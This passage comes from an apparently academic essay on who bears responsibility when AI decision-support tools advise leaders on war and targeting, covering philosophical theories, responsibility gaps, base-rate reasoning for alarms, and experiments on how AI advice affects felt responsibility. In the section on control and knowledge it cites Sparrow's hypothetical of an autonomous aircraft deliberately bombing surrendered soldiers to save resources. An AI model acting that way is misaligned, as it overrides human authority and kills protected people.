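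States don't suffer either, so if Sparrow's condition applied to everything, no state could be responsible for a war of aggression, only the people in it. Erskine rejects the condition partly for this reason. In her terms, Sparrow assumes that a moral agent must also be a moral patient, a being to which others owe moral concern. She thinks states are agents but not patients, and she denies that blaming something makes sense only if we can punish it. Sparrow could reply that a state suffers through its citizens, but they may be the wrong ones, since sanctions can hurt people who opposed the war. Punishment can also serve to deter others or prevent a repetition, and a machine might respond to some penalties designed for those purposes. Sparrow acknowledges that he is assuming the link to suffering, and a reader who doesn't share the assumption has little reason to accept his conclusion.

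His test would be hard to apply, too. He requires the machine both to have the right inner states and to express them convincingly, but people are very easily convinced. Erskine recounts the trial of a many-legged robot, modelled on a stick insect, that cleared mines by treading on them. It lost a leg with each explosion and carried on until it was dragging itself along on the last one. The colonel stopped the trial because he thought it inhumane, although the engineer thought it was going very well. If a simple machine can move an army officer like that, a language model that writes fluently about its remorse will move many ministers, whether or not it feels any.

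### Machines compared with companies

Of these writers, List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, is the most open to holding machines responsible. He begins with organisations, which he thinks can be regarded as a kind of artificial intelligence made of people instead of electronics. One of his examples is the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the ferry company was sloppy from top to bottom, but no one was found legally responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. List thinks that holding the company itself responsible might have made up the shortfall.

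List recognises that a shortfall in responsibility isn't enough to make something responsible. There may be nobody to blame after a hurricane, but no one concludes that the hurricane is guilty. He sets three conditions for responsibility. The entity must be able to make judgements about right and wrong and respond to them, have the information it needs to assess its choices, and control which option it takes. Some companies meet the first condition with the help of ethics committees and compliance departments. Outsiders can put moral reasons to such a company and get a reasoned answer, which they can't do with a volcano or a dog. List sees no reason in principle why electronic systems could not meet all three conditions, although he did not claim in 2021 that any did.

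List's first condition looks less remote now than it did when he proposed it. A minister can tell a language model that its plan would starve a town, and the model may agree and propose another. This could show that the model responds to moral reasons, or just that it gives way when people object. Researchers could investigate this by testing whether it gives way just as readily to bad arguments. Being open to this kind of test is an advantage of List's approach over Sparrow's.

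The control condition matters more for an adviser, and it would still matter if the model passed every test of moral reasoning. A decision-support tool controls at most what it recommends, not whether the aircraft take off. So even on the view most generous to machines, the tool could be responsible only for bad advice, as a negligent head of intelligence would be, while the people who had the power to refuse are responsible for the decision to bomb.

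List himself discusses the weak point in his comparison. A company can answer moral criticism because its members can, but an AI system has no members to give it that ability. List replies that different mechanisms might produce the same ability, as different materials can run the same program. That may be so, but the example of companies shows only that the ability can come from human members, which machines lack.

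List would have regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems are fit to be held responsible, or if people or organisations formally take over the responsibility. He wants to prevent anyone from escaping liability by saying that "the algorithm did it". Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, objects that requiring "moral" AI is too demanding, given the technical difficulties and the other ways of checking a system's quality. He adds that transferring liability works only by applying rules about group responsibility that need their own justification, so AI requires no special rules. He seems to be right about advisory tools, because a government can accept responsibility for using a tool that has no conscience.

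### Responsibility without fault

These writers all agree that a thing must have certain abilities before anyone can hold it responsible, but they disagree about which ones. Floridi (2016) largely leaves the question aside in *Faultless responsibility* and focuses on harms that arise when many morally neutral actions combine. Those who act may include people, programs, and teams that depend on software. Since none of them meant any harm, nobody can be held responsible under an ethics based only on intentions.

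Floridi borrows a solution from neural network training. When a network gives a wrong output, the training procedure sends the error backwards and adjusts the connections that contributed to it. In Floridi's version, one identifies the harm and everything that helped cause it, then treats every contributor as equally and fully responsible, and repeats the process until the results are acceptable. A contributor is let off if it can show it had no part in the harm. He compares this with strict liability, the legal rule that makes people answer for some kinds of damage even if they were not at fault.

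Floridi's examples are two Dutch court cases. Traffic rules allowed two cyclists to ride side by side, but not three. When a third joined a pair, the Supreme Court held all three responsible in 1948, because any of them could easily have put it right. In 1931 the same court had held only the fourth boat responsible when it moored alongside three others where only three were allowed, because the others could not have moved so easily. Floridi argues that if everyone knows beforehand that they can all be held responsible, they will watch each other and the harm may never happen. He accepts that this rule can be unfair to someone who could have done nothing, and calls such cases tragic.

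Holding everyone involved responsible could be a sensible way to run the long chain of work behind a forecast. One contractor labels old border incidents, another sets the level at which the tool raises an alarm, and an analyst passes the result upwards. Each step may be harmless in itself, but if they all expected to answer for a false alarm, one of them might ask more questions. The theory applies only to morally neutral actions, though, so it does not cover a cabinet's order to bomb an airfield.

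The more serious objection is that Floridi calls a program "responsible" in a sense that doesn't involve blame. He requires only that the program has some control over its actions, interacts with its surroundings and can learn. Engineers can correct such a program, but they can also correct a thermostat without blaming it. Erskine finds the idea of faultless moral responsibility close to a contradiction. The idea is harmless as a method for improving a system, provided nobody concludes that a program in the network has accepted some of the blame. Even a minister who drew that conclusion would be no less responsible, because Floridi holds every contributor fully responsible, however many there are.

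### Three ministers and a tool

Many people think of blame as a fixed sum, which implies that ministers could reduce their guilt by consulting more machines. On this view, if three ministers start a wrongful war, each bears a third of the blame. If a decision-support tool advised them and counts as a fourth contributor, each minister's share falls to 25%. With 97 tools it would fall to 1%, even though the ministers had started the same war.

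Even if blame can be divided, a tool that isn't a moral agent can't bear any of it. If three ministers and the tool are each assigned 25%, the tool's quarter either goes back to the ministers, who then bear a third each, or belongs to no one. Anyone who says the ministers don't bear that quarter has to explain why buying the software reduced the victims' claim against them.

Erskine's answer doesn't depend on what the fourth contributor is. In arguing against "democratizing" blame, she said that people who deliberately act together for a common goal don't reduce each other's responsibility. She has in mind outcomes that none of them could have brought about alone, such as a bombing that needs one country's aircraft and another's bases. The second country is a moral agent in its own right, yet the first is no less responsible for the bombing. If a real partner doesn't reduce responsibility,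 an imagined one can't either. The ministers would therefore be just as responsible as they are now even if the first premise were wrong and an AI model were a moral agent.

Three ministers can each be 100% to blame for a war, even though that adds up to 300%, because blame is more like a judgement about each person than a quantity to be shared out, and any number of people can deserve the same judgement. Compensation does have to be shared out. If a war does $90 million of damage, the victims can't claim the full sum from each of three ministers, so a court has to decide how much each one pays. Much of the appeal of the 25% view probably comes from confusing blame with compensation.

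Full responsibility also need not mean equal blame. A minister who pressed for the strike and hid the embassy's cable is more to blame than a colleague who believed her. The colleague is less to blame because he was deceived, not because others shared the decision. An AI tool may likewise affect how much a minister could have known, and so how far we should excuse her. That is a different argument from saying that the tool bears some of the responsibility, but people who make one often end up making the other.

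A more inventive suggestion is that the ministers and the tool together form a new agent. The philosopher David Storrs-Fox spoke at the University of Oxford workshop *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* (2025) on whether a mixed group of humans and AI could be blameworthy. If such a group could be, the obvious candidate is the state, which has long made decisions with the help of things that aren't people, such as archives, procedures and satellites. A state that adds a forecasting model to these is responsible for using it properly. The ministers are still responsible too, because, as Erskine says of war, individuals remain responsible for their own contributions to what the organisation does.

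### Why a better tool may mean a heavier duty

Erskine thinks people with a better tool have more to answer for. This view again starts with O'Neill's observation that people who take on a role gain powers to act and foresee that they would not naturally have. A president sees secret intelligence and commands an army, so people expect more of her than of a private citizen. Erskine thinks a decision-support tool adds to people's powers in the same way, so we should expect more of a soldier with an AI-enabled weapon, or of a state that uses software to judge whether it may go to war, in proportion to what the tool enables them to do.

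Attackers have always had a duty to take care not to kill civilians. A bomber crew flying at night with a paper map could do little to protect a family in the house next to the target. A commander can do a good deal if her software can show that family's movements over the past week, and if she doesn't look, she can no longer say that she had no way of knowing.

This only works if the tool improves the user's ability to judge, and some tools don't. A tool that produces a hundred targets a day where analysts used to produce ten increases the commander's power to attack, but if she has no more time to review them, it cuts the time she can give each target by nine-tenths. Erskine's principle therefore has to be applied with care. The commander can't do a hundred proper checks in the time ten used to take, so she shouldn't be required to. Her duty is probably to approve fewer attacks, which she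 can do. An opaque forecast poses a similar problem because it gives a prime minister a number without helping her judge whether it is right.

Filler applies the principle to a harder case, in which a commander can choose between a human process that is predictable but slower or less discriminating, and an AI-enabled one that is more precise but less proven. Filler says that if she knowingly chooses the human process, she accepts avoidable harm for the sake of her own "moral safety". But if the tool is less proven, she may not know that it is more precise. A developer's assurance would not oblige her to use it. Good evidence might, so her first duty would be to find out whether such evidence exists.

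## Is the person who follows a machine's advice always fully responsible?

A commander can look hard for evidence that a tool works, find plenty, and still not know why it marked a particular house as a weapons store. If the house turns out to have held a family, she may say that she couldn't have known. Erskine criticizes people who think a machine has taken over part of their responsibility, but this commander is offering an excuse, without claiming that the machine is responsible for anything. If the excuse is good, she is right to feel less responsible than if she had picked the house herself, and she hasn't misplaced any responsibility.

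### Control and knowledge

It is usually unfair to blame people for what they couldn't control or couldn't have known. Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that people are responsible for an action only if they know the facts surrounding it and can freely choose between alternatives in light of those facts. With ordinary machines, the maker passes control to the user by explaining in a manual what the machine will do. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible because everybody knows how candles behave, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

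No manual can do this for a machine that learns. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. He misses a meeting, and somebody loses a lot of money. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory. Nobody had enough control over the lift to deserve the blame, so Matthias counts this as a responsibility gap.

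If developers stop training a decision-support tool before they deliver it, an army can test it in a way that nobody could test the lift. But Matthias also points out that a neural network contains no list of what it has learned. Testers can see how it handles the cases they try, but they have to guess how it will handle others.

Sparrow applies the argument to war. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. The more autonomous such a machine is, he argues, the less fair it is to blame its programmers or the officer who sent it. Yet he thinks someone must answer for every death in war, as the least respect we owe an enemy. He also thinks grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen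 in any war, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody to blame.

Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023) argue that a responsibility gap can also have an advantage, because being responsible for wrongdoing is bad for the wrongdoer. If your daughter has been in a fight, you hope that she didn't start it, even if nobody will ever find out who did. So if a human and a machine would make the same mistakes, leaving the decision to the machine spares a person from having done wrong. They claim this is only one reason among others. In war it seems a weak one, since a government would be sparing its own officers while leaving the relatives without the answer they want.

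### Why an adviser is different

Sparrow accepted that, in the short to medium term, the problem would not arise if a human had to approve every use of lethal force. He expected armed forces to drop this requirement eventually, as battles became faster.

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's definition of a responsibility gap, which Mainz and colleagues adopt, helps to explain why the approval matters. A gap arises when something that can act but can't be responsible does something, nobody else is fully responsible for it, and a normal human who did the same thing would be. An autonomous weapon that bombs the wrong people could create such a gap. A decision-support tool might create one for its bad advice, but the bombing is the commander's own act.

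*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) gives an example in which requiring human approval prevents a mistake. Threat-recognition software flags an unarmed man for reasons its users could not have predicted, but a human looks at the video, sees that he has no weapon, and leaves him alone.

The human gets this right because the mistake is visible on the video. A tool that picks out a man based on six months of phone records may be wrong in a way that no footage would reveal. Requiring the commander's approval gives her control, since she can refuse, but not the knowledge to judge whether the tool is right. Matthias considers having an expert check each of a machine's diagnoses, but rejects the idea because the machine is meant for places without experts. Armed forces have experts, but they buy these tools partly because those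 experts can't review all the material.

### Reasons that a user can assess

In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Baum, Mantel and colleagues argue that a human in the loop can't bear responsibility without the right kind of knowledge. Their example is Herbert, a personnel manager whose company uses a tool to rank applicants. The tool has a hidden bias against Black women and recommends rejecting one of them, April. An accreditation body has certified the tool, so Herbert reasonably trusts it and rejects April.

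Herbert knows that he is rejecting April, but he can't know that he is discriminating against her. According to Baum and colleagues, people are responsible for an action only under descriptions they could have known applied to it. Someone who turns on a light and, through a freak wiring fault, electrocutes a neighbour is responsible for turning on the light but not for the electrocution. Similarly, a commander might be responsible for approving a strike but not for killing a family.

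In a second version of the story, Herbert has read the applications himself and put April in his top three, but the tool leaves her out. It may be biased, or it may have detected that people with her qualifications soon leave for better jobs, which Herbert didn't know. He can't tell which, so whatever he decides is arbitrary. Baum and colleagues see a dilemma. The tool adds nothing when its selection matches Herbert's, but when the two differ and his own reasons aren't conclusive, which is when it could help most, he no longer knows whether he is choosing well.

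Their solution is a tool that gives its reasons, meaning the information that actually led to its output, in a form that Herbert can weigh against his own reasons. If the tool had relied on April's postcode and her attendance at a historically Black college, he would have grounds for suspicion. If it had relied on how long similar employees stayed, he could decide how much that mattered.

This is good advice for anyone building a targeting tool, but the excuse is weaker in war than in hiring. Herbert has to choose somebody, and he could do harm either way. A commander who can't tell whether a house is a weapons store or a home usually has the option of not bombing it. She knows she is uncertain, so if she goes ahead she is responsible for killing people on a guess. Her position is closer to Herbert's if rockets from the house could hit a town within the hour, because then waiting may also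 kill people.

If users are more responsible when a machine gives reasons for its advice, an officer who is worried about blame has a motive to prefer a tool that gives none. Armies therefore shouldn't let users decide how much explanation they get.

### Whose judgement does the decision express?

A user could have all her facts right and still make a decision that isn't really her own. Zeiser (2024), in *Owning Decisions*, calls this an attributability gap. In his sense, a decision is attributable to someone if it reflects that person's own judgements about what matters.

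Zeiser also uses the example of a recruiter, Susan, who wants a diverse workforce, sometimes puts team spirit first, and is wary of workaholics. To save time, she uses a tool that ranks candidates, but she can't see exactly how it weighs experience against education or how it treats a candidate's stated commitment to diversity. If she follows its ranking, her choice reflects values she never endorsed. This holds even if the tool makes no factual mistakes, and even if the values behind the ranking happen to match hers, because the match would be luck.

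Matthias considers three remedies. Developers could show users which values a tool relies on, let users adjust them, or restrict the tool to describing the situation and leave recommendations to people. The third remedy doesn't fully remove the developers' values, because descriptions depend on values too. Matthias mentions a program that looks for lung cancer in microscope images. Its developers judged a missed cancer to be worse than a false alarm, so they made sure the program would hardly ever miss one, and accepted that it would wrongly alarm more healthy people. Anyone who builds a tool to warn of military attacks has to make a similar choice, and a false alarm from that tool might start a war. A minister who reads only "attack likely" is relying on the developers' judgment about which error is worse.

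Zeiser is right that something is missing from such decisions, but it matters less for blame than it first seems. He says that someone who can't explain a decision because she relied on an opaque tool may still deserve blame for negligence, and that people reveal a good deal about themselves by how sure they want to be before they act. A commander who approves strikes because of a score she doesn't understand shows how little certainty she needs before killing someone, and that judgement is entirely her own.

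Armies also don't want officers to choose targets by their personal values, the way Susan chooses colleagues. Officers apply rules that their state has set. The more serious danger is that the design choices Lubin describes replace the state's values with a contractor's.

### Tracing responsibility back

Another reply to the excuse is to look at what the person did earlier. A drunk driver may have no control over the car when he hits someone, but we still blame him because he had control when he decided to drink. Philosophers call this tracing. Mainz and colleagues note that if tracing always works, there may be no responsibility gaps.

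A commander who can't make sense of a tool during an attack could have learned more about it in the months before. Filler thinks that commanders who can't say when, why and in what conditions a system is reliable have not earned the authority to delegate lethal action to it. He attributes any gap in accountability to an institution's choice or negligence, never to the technology. He compares the commander with the captain of a US Navy ship, who loses her post after a negligent collision even if she was asleep in her cabin. But relieving a captain of command doesn't show that she deserved blame, because a navy may have good reasons to make captains answer for everything on board, whether or not they are at fault.

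Baum and colleagues are more doubtful about tracing, because it works only if the earlier choice was itself a fault. A thoroughly tested tool may still produce a terrible output in an unusual combination of circumstances. Or the tool may be the best that anyone could have built, but unavoidably give a few bad results along with many good ones. In either case, nobody did wrong by building or buying it.

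Responsibility requires less foresight than this objection implies. A drunk driver is responsible for hitting a pedestrian because he knew that drunk drivers hit people, even though he didn't know whom he would hit. If a tool is wrong about one house in ten, a commander who approves a hundred strikes without further checks can expect about ten of them to hit the wrong house. She can't treat those mistakes as surprises just because she didn't know which strikes they would be. She may still be able to argue that every other method would have killed more people. That would be a good defence, but in making it she would accept that the decision to use the tool was hers.

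She can therefore be right to feel less responsible in the case of a particular house, but wrong to feel less responsible for relying on the tool. That feeling is more accurate in people who never chose to rely on it. If an army orders a lieutenant to use a program, he has made no earlier choice to which responsibility could be traced. People in a procurement office, a software company and a ministry made the choices that matter.

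### Many hands

When many people contribute to a harm, it can be hard to find out who is responsible, and if each contribution was harmless in itself, perhaps nobody is. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Baum and colleagues add that companies can exploit the confusion to escape blame they deserve.

In *Integrators at war*, Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2026) point out that most discussions leave out the integrators, who fit an AI tool into the way a government or an army already works. Integrators work between the developers who build the tool and the leaders who use it, and include project managers, lawyers and specialists in how people use machines. They have to tell developers what the users need and teach users what the output means. In a 2025 draft of the article, Müller and colleagues observed that when something goes wrong, people commonly blame "design faults" or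 "user error", and so overlook the integrators.

Müller and colleagues give an example that involves no AI. In 2025 senior American officials discussed a coming attack in Yemen on the messaging app Signal and accidentally included a journalist. The encryption worked, but one official's phone had stored the wrong number after an automatic suggestion, and nothing in the app checked who the number belonged to. Müller and colleagues think trained integrators would have spotted the danger if consulted.

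Integrators can affect a decision about war without anyone noticing. Müller and colleagues cite a 2003 trial of American military planning software in which users kept asking for one simple way to enter information and avoided the richer method available. Under similar pressure, an integrator might put a single figure on a prime minister's screen and leave the rate of false alarms in an appendix. The prime minister would then know less than the developers about the system's errors, even though nobody had lied to her.

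But putting most of the blame on the integrators would be unfair. Politicians can overrule them, and can dismiss those who are outside consultants. Integrators also have hardly anyone to test a system with, because very few people ever decide whether to go to war. They can rarely tell afterwards whether the system's advice was wrong.

Filler divides responsibility among the many people involved according to their roles. Developers answer for the flaws they could have foreseen, operators for judging the situation in front of them, commanders for authorising the tool's use, and states for the rules that govern it. His principle is that responsibility follows authority, which also covers integrators, though he doesn't mention them. Suppose a developer's manual states how often the alarms are false, but an integrator leaves the figure out of the display because ministers like a simple one, and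 the prime minister never asks for it. The integrator is to blame for hiding something important and the prime minister for not asking an obvious question, and neither fault reduces the other. If the integrator had objected in writing and a minister had overruled him, the minister would bear most of the blame for the display.

A real responsibility gap exists only if everyone did their part well. This can happen, but an inquiry should conclude that it did only after checking what each person did. The involvement of many people isn't enough to show it.

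### An alarm that is right 15% of the time

Ministers can know a good deal about an opaque tool without understanding how it works. Suppose a warning tool catches 90% of real preparations for an attack and raises a false alarm in 5% of other cases, and that 1% of all cases are real. As in the earlier example of military build-ups, false alarms outnumber the real ones. Out of 10,000 cases, the tool catches 90 of the 100 real ones but also raises false alarms in 495 of the other 9,900:

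P(attack | alarm) = (0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.15

A government that struck first at every alarm would forestall 90 attacks, but it would also strike 495 times when no attack was coming. The alarm is still useful. The chance of an attack is 1% before the tool is consulted, about 15% if it raises an alarm and about 0.1% if it doesn't, so a prime minister who ignored the alarm would be careless too.

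She can do this sum, or have someone do it for her, without knowing anything about neural networks. If she orders a strike because of the alarm alone, she can know that her reason for starting a war is probably false. Her ignorance is an excuse only if somebody gave her the wrong figures or nobody could have worked them out.

She should first ask where the 1% comes from. It might be the share of all military exercises that turn into attacks. If she has other reasons to think this crisis is unusually bad, and that one case in ten like it would be a real attack, the same alarm is right about 67% of the time. Deciding which past cases resemble this one takes knowledge of the neighbour's politics, which the tool may not have.

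She should also ask whether any independent evidence supports the alarm. If a second tool has the same error rates and makes its mistakes separately, an alarm from both is right about 77% of the time. But if both tools rely on the same satellite pictures, the second alarm may add almost nothing, and an enemy can fool both with dummy tanks.

The tool's 90% detection rate matters less than it seems to. Attacks are rare, so the tool may have been tested on only ten and caught nine. With so few cases, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 56% to nearly 100%. Yet across that range, the chance that an alarm is right only varies between about 10% and 17%, while halving the rate of false alarms would raise it to 27%. The prime minister therefore learns more by asking how often the tool raises false alarms than by asking what share of attacks it catches.

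Which error the developers considered worse also matters. They could set the tool to catch 99% of real preparations and accept false alarms in 20% of other cases, but then fewer than 5% of its alarms would be right. That setting might be sensible if they expected a government to respond to an alarm with a reconnaissance flight, but it would be terrible for a government that intended to send bombers. So the prime minister has to know what kind of response the developers had in mind, and whether she could start with a minor, reversible one. Moving her own aircraft out of range and telephoning the neighbour's president would both be reasonable if the alarm had a 15% chance of being right.

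### When is it right to defer?

Everybody who governs relies on experts whose work they can't check, and it would be strange to forbid this only when the expert is a machine. Wood and Rebera start from a presumption against using opaque tools, but set it aside if a tool clearly improves on the alternatives. They treat good judgement as something people can run out of. In their example, a commander watches an enemy mobilise aircraft and ground units. She can cope for now, but not if the enemy opens another front, and her colleagues are as busy as she is. She may then responsibly let a tool take over work such as analysing surveillance, to keep her judgement for the decisions that need it most.

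But she has to judge how tired she is while she is tired. Wood and Rebera reply that this takes honesty and self-knowledge, and that superiors should keep such tools away from commanders who lack these qualities. An army could also decide in advance, when nobody is tired, which tasks a commander may hand over.

Filler's claim that refusing a better tool can also be wrong rests on an old idea about politics, the problem of dirty hands. Leaders sometimes have to do harm to prevent something worse, and they remain guilty of it even when they chose correctly. A commander who refuses a tool can still incur this guilt. Filler has in mind tools under rigorous constraints, and he says that nobody can ethically use a system they can't reliably understand in the setting where they use it. He therefore doesn't conclude that a commander must use the newest tool, and a simpler, more predictable one may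 be the better choice.

Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, worries about the opposite mistake. He admits that people have a dismal record of predicting wars. In February 2022, both Russian and Western experts expected Russia to overwhelm Ukraine quickly. But he doubts that AI can give a useful probability of success, because success means something different in each war. For Ukraine it could mean retaking Crimea, regaining all the territory lost since 2022, or just surviving as an independent country. In Libya in 2011, a forecast that NATO would win would have been correct, but NATO's governments would have learned nothing from it about the country's collapse afterwards.

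Renic also recalls that American officials in Vietnam trusted statistics such as the enemy body count and underestimated how long the other side was willing to fight. Leaders evidently can become overconfident without AI, and a forecast of a long and costly war might even have made some of these officials hesitate. Renic would probably reply that software worsens the habit of trusting numbers by supplying more of them, faster, to people who already lean towards action. Goalkeepers facing a penalty show a similar bias, as they tend to dive even when they would do better to stay where they are. He wants governments to keep some slack in their procedures so that there is time to argue about what a war is for.

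The two arguments apply best to different decisions. Filler's argument works when two methods aim at the same result and people can compare how often each is right, as with estimates of how many people are in a building. A commander who rejects the better estimate because she dislikes computers accepts deaths she could have avoided. Nobody can make that comparison for forecasts of how a war will end. Filler also warns that predictions of an enemy's intentions offer false precision and make leaders readier to strike first. A prime minister may therefore have a duty to listen to a well-tested warning tool, because she might not otherwise notice that a risk had risen from 1% to 15%, but she has no duty to believe a figure for how well the war would go.

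## Do people feel less responsible when a machine advises them?

In several experiments, people who made decisions with a machine's help said they felt less responsible than when they decided alone. The drop was usually small, and much smaller than among people who take orders from another person. Other experiments show that people readily follow a machine's advice, even when it is worthless. But there is little evidence that people who feel less responsible then use more force.

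Following advice and feeling less responsible are separate outcomes, as the faulty calculator example showed. Researchers measure the first by counting how often people change their answers after getting advice, and the second by asking people to rate their own responsibility.

A third outcome is the sense of agency, the feeling of being the author of one's actions and their effects. People's own reports of it are unreliable because most of us like to look responsible, so psychologists often have them estimate time instead. A participant presses a key, a tone sounds a fraction of a second later, and the participant guesses how long the gap was. The gap seems shorter to people who chose to press the key than to people whose finger moved involuntarily, for example because of a magnetic pulse to the brain. Psychologists therefore treat a short estimate as a sign of a strong sense of agency.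 The method may detect feelings that people wouldn't admit to, but pressing a key to sound a tone is very different from carrying out an air strike.

### Cadets playing drone operators

The most relevant experiments on felt responsibility come from the Royal Military Academy in Brussels. In *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023) showed 31 cadets a simulated radar display of a thousand friendly soldiers in groups of ten. In two-thirds of the trials, the display also showed one enemy. Leaving the enemy alone would lose five friendly soldiers. Attacking would kill the enemy but, in the hard cases, might also kill 10, 20 or 30 friendly soldiers nearby. The probability of killing them ranged from 10% to 50%, depending on how close they were to the enemy.

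Each cadet did the task with three levels of help. At the lowest level, the display only marked the area in which friendly soldiers were at risk. The middle level added a coloured scale showing how great the risk was. At the highest level, a yes-or-no recommendation replaced the scale, favouring whichever choice had the lower expected losses. For instance, if 20 soldiers each faced a 40% risk, an attack would kill eight of them on average, so the tool recommended holding fire, which would lose five.

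The cadets rated their responsibility on a scale from −100 to 100, averaging 84 with the least help, 72 with the risk scale and 59 with the recommendation. Both kinds of extra help lowered the ratings significantly, but the difference between the risk scale and the recommendation could have been due to chance. The cadets' time estimates did not change with the level of help, perhaps because they pressed the key themselves every time. The share of trials in which they attacked did not change significantly either.

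*Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) used a larger design to compare an aggressive AI adviser, a conservative one and no adviser. This time the advice influenced cadets' choices in the morally difficult trials. Cadets also reported feeling less responsible with either AI than with no adviser, so the drop doesn't seem to depend on a machine pushing people towards violence. The time estimates are harder to interpret because they suggested a stronger sense of agency in the morally difficult trials than in the easy ones, whereas the pilot had found the reverse. It would be unwise to rely on them much until someone explains the difference.

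Another experiment from the same group added time pressure. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025), 36 cadets and officers had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide on an attack that might harm civilians, allies or infrastructure. They rated their responsibility after seeing the outcome of each decision, again on the scale from −100 to 100. The average rating was 75 without AI and 69 with it, and 73 with 15 seconds to decide and 71 with 4. These differences equal about three points for AI and one point for time pressure on a scale from 0 to 100.

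Salatino and colleagues report only one effect on attacks, that of the situation. Participants attacked in 96% of the trials where an attack was clearly justified, 60% of the morally difficult ones and 2% of those where it was clearly wrong. The researchers had expected people in a hurry to rely more on the AI and to decide differently as a result, but they report no effect of time pressure on attacks.

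The same group has found a drop three times, although the participants all came from one academy and did similar tasks. Even the lowest average rating, 79 out of 100, is high. A cadet who gives that rating does not think the machine has replaced him as the decision-maker. He might think it shares the responsibility, which is the milder mistake the foreign minister made in the imaginary cabinet.

A cadet who reports feeling less responsible when a tool advises him may not be making a mistake, though. In the pilot, cadets rated how responsible they felt for their decisions. Someone who answers 79 instead of 92 may mean that the tool deserves some of the blame, but he may only mean that it helped him reach the decision, which is true. The ratings fell even when the tool just displayed a risk scale, which hardly anyone would regard as a fellow decision-maker. So the second meaning probably explains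 at least part of the drop. A better questionnaire would have separate questions about who caused the deaths, whose job it was to check, and who deserves blame.

The pilot's design may also have exaggerated the effect. Every cadet worked with all three levels of help and gave a rating after each, so the cadets could easily guess that the researchers were testing whether the help made a difference. The drop was much smaller in the time-pressure experiment, where participants gave a rating after every decision.

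### When only one option is left

A machine can also influence a decision by taking options away. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 274 people recruited online. Each participant watched ten videos of a delivery drone in flight. When the drone ran into trouble, six possible actions appeared on the screen, and the participant had seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe. Depending on their group, participants could choose from six, four, two or only one of the actions.

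In the first nine rounds, the AI always left the correct action available, but in the tenth, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated how strongly they agreed that they were responsible for it. Those with only one option felt less responsible than everyone else, and felt that they had done less to cause the crash and had understood less about it. There was no significant difference between having two, four or six options, so the AI could limit participants' choices considerably without noticeably reducing their sense of responsibility, as long as it left them more than one option.

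The lower ratings in the single-option group seem reasonable. These participants could only accept the AI's choice or do nothing while the drone was in trouble, and across all the groups people rejected every action in fewer than 2% of decisions. If anything, the other groups felt too responsible, since no available action would have saved the drone, although they couldn't have known that.

An officer whose screen shows one target to confirm or reject is in a similar position to the people with a single option. But rejecting every action did nothing for a drone in trouble, while her rejection usually means that nobody gets bombed. She has a real alternative, even if the display makes rejecting look like a failure to act. If she feels as powerless as they did, she is underestimating her responsibility.

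The experiment also offers evidence on whether people pass their responsibility to the machine. If they do, they should rate the machine as more responsible when they rate themselves as less responsible. The evidence is unclear because *Don't blame me* states in its abstract that ratings of the AI did not differ between the groups, but reports in its results a significant difference between the group with one option and the group with six. In every group, participants held the AI about as responsible as its developer. Faas and colleagues infer that people treated the AI as a moral agent. This inference goes too far because participants rated the statement "The system was responsible for the crash of the drone," which one can agree with in a purely causal sense.

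Participants made better decisions when the AI left them a single option, but no better with two options than with six. The single-option version was also the one that made them feel less responsible, so an army that cared only about accuracy would have a reason to choose it.

### Machines compared with people

Even without a machine, a leader hardly ever decides alone, because she has generals, intelligence chiefs and colleagues to advise her. So it matters whether advice from a machine makes her feel less responsible than the same advice from a person would. An experiment that compares advice from a machine with no advice can't settle that.

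Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found the opposite of what Erskine fears. They ran four studies with about 1,800 people, who read about a two-member lending team at a bank. The team had done something wrong, such as discriminating against loan applicants, and the story left unclear who was at fault. Some participants imagined being on the team, with either an AI or a human colleague. In all three studies that asked these participants to rate their own responsibility, they accepted more of it when their colleague was an AI. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average ratings were 48 with an AI colleague and 41 with a human one in the first of these studies, 59 and 48 in the second, and 56 and 45 in the third.

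Nyilasy and colleagues think this happens because people see an AI as working within limits that others have set, so the human seems to be the one who could have objected. Erskine's second premise is that people tend to treat the tool as a moral agent. These participants apparently did the reverse, even though it made them look worse. However, they were only imagining the situation. Nobody had turned down a real applicant, so participants could accept blame without facing any consequences.

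The two sets of results could both be right if people feel most responsible when they decide alone, a little less responsible with a machine, and less still with another person. In that case, a government that added a forecasting tool to its existing advisers might make its ministers feel slightly less responsible, while one that replaced human analysts with the tool might make them feel more responsible. None of these experiments compares all three arrangements in the same task, which would be needed to find out.

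Orders from another person have a much larger effect. Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018), in *Only giving orders?*, had women in groups of three take turns as commander, agent and victim. The agent could press a key that gave the victim a real, painful electric shock. In one condition, the agent decided for herself and earned five cents for each shock. In the other, the commander told her each time whether to deliver it, and both earned the money.

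Agents rated their responsibility at 89% when they were free to choose, but only 41% when they were following orders. In a second experiment with different participants, the figures were 83% and 37%. Orders therefore lowered responsibility ratings by more than 45 points, while AI help lowered them by 3 to 13 points in the two Belgian experiments with comparable figures. The comparison is rough because the tasks and questions differed, and because the agents had to obey while the cadets could ignore the AI. That last difference may matter most. Faas and colleagues also found that people felt less responsible when they had no real choice. An officially advisory tool could have much the same effect as an order if officers expect trouble whenever they overrule it.

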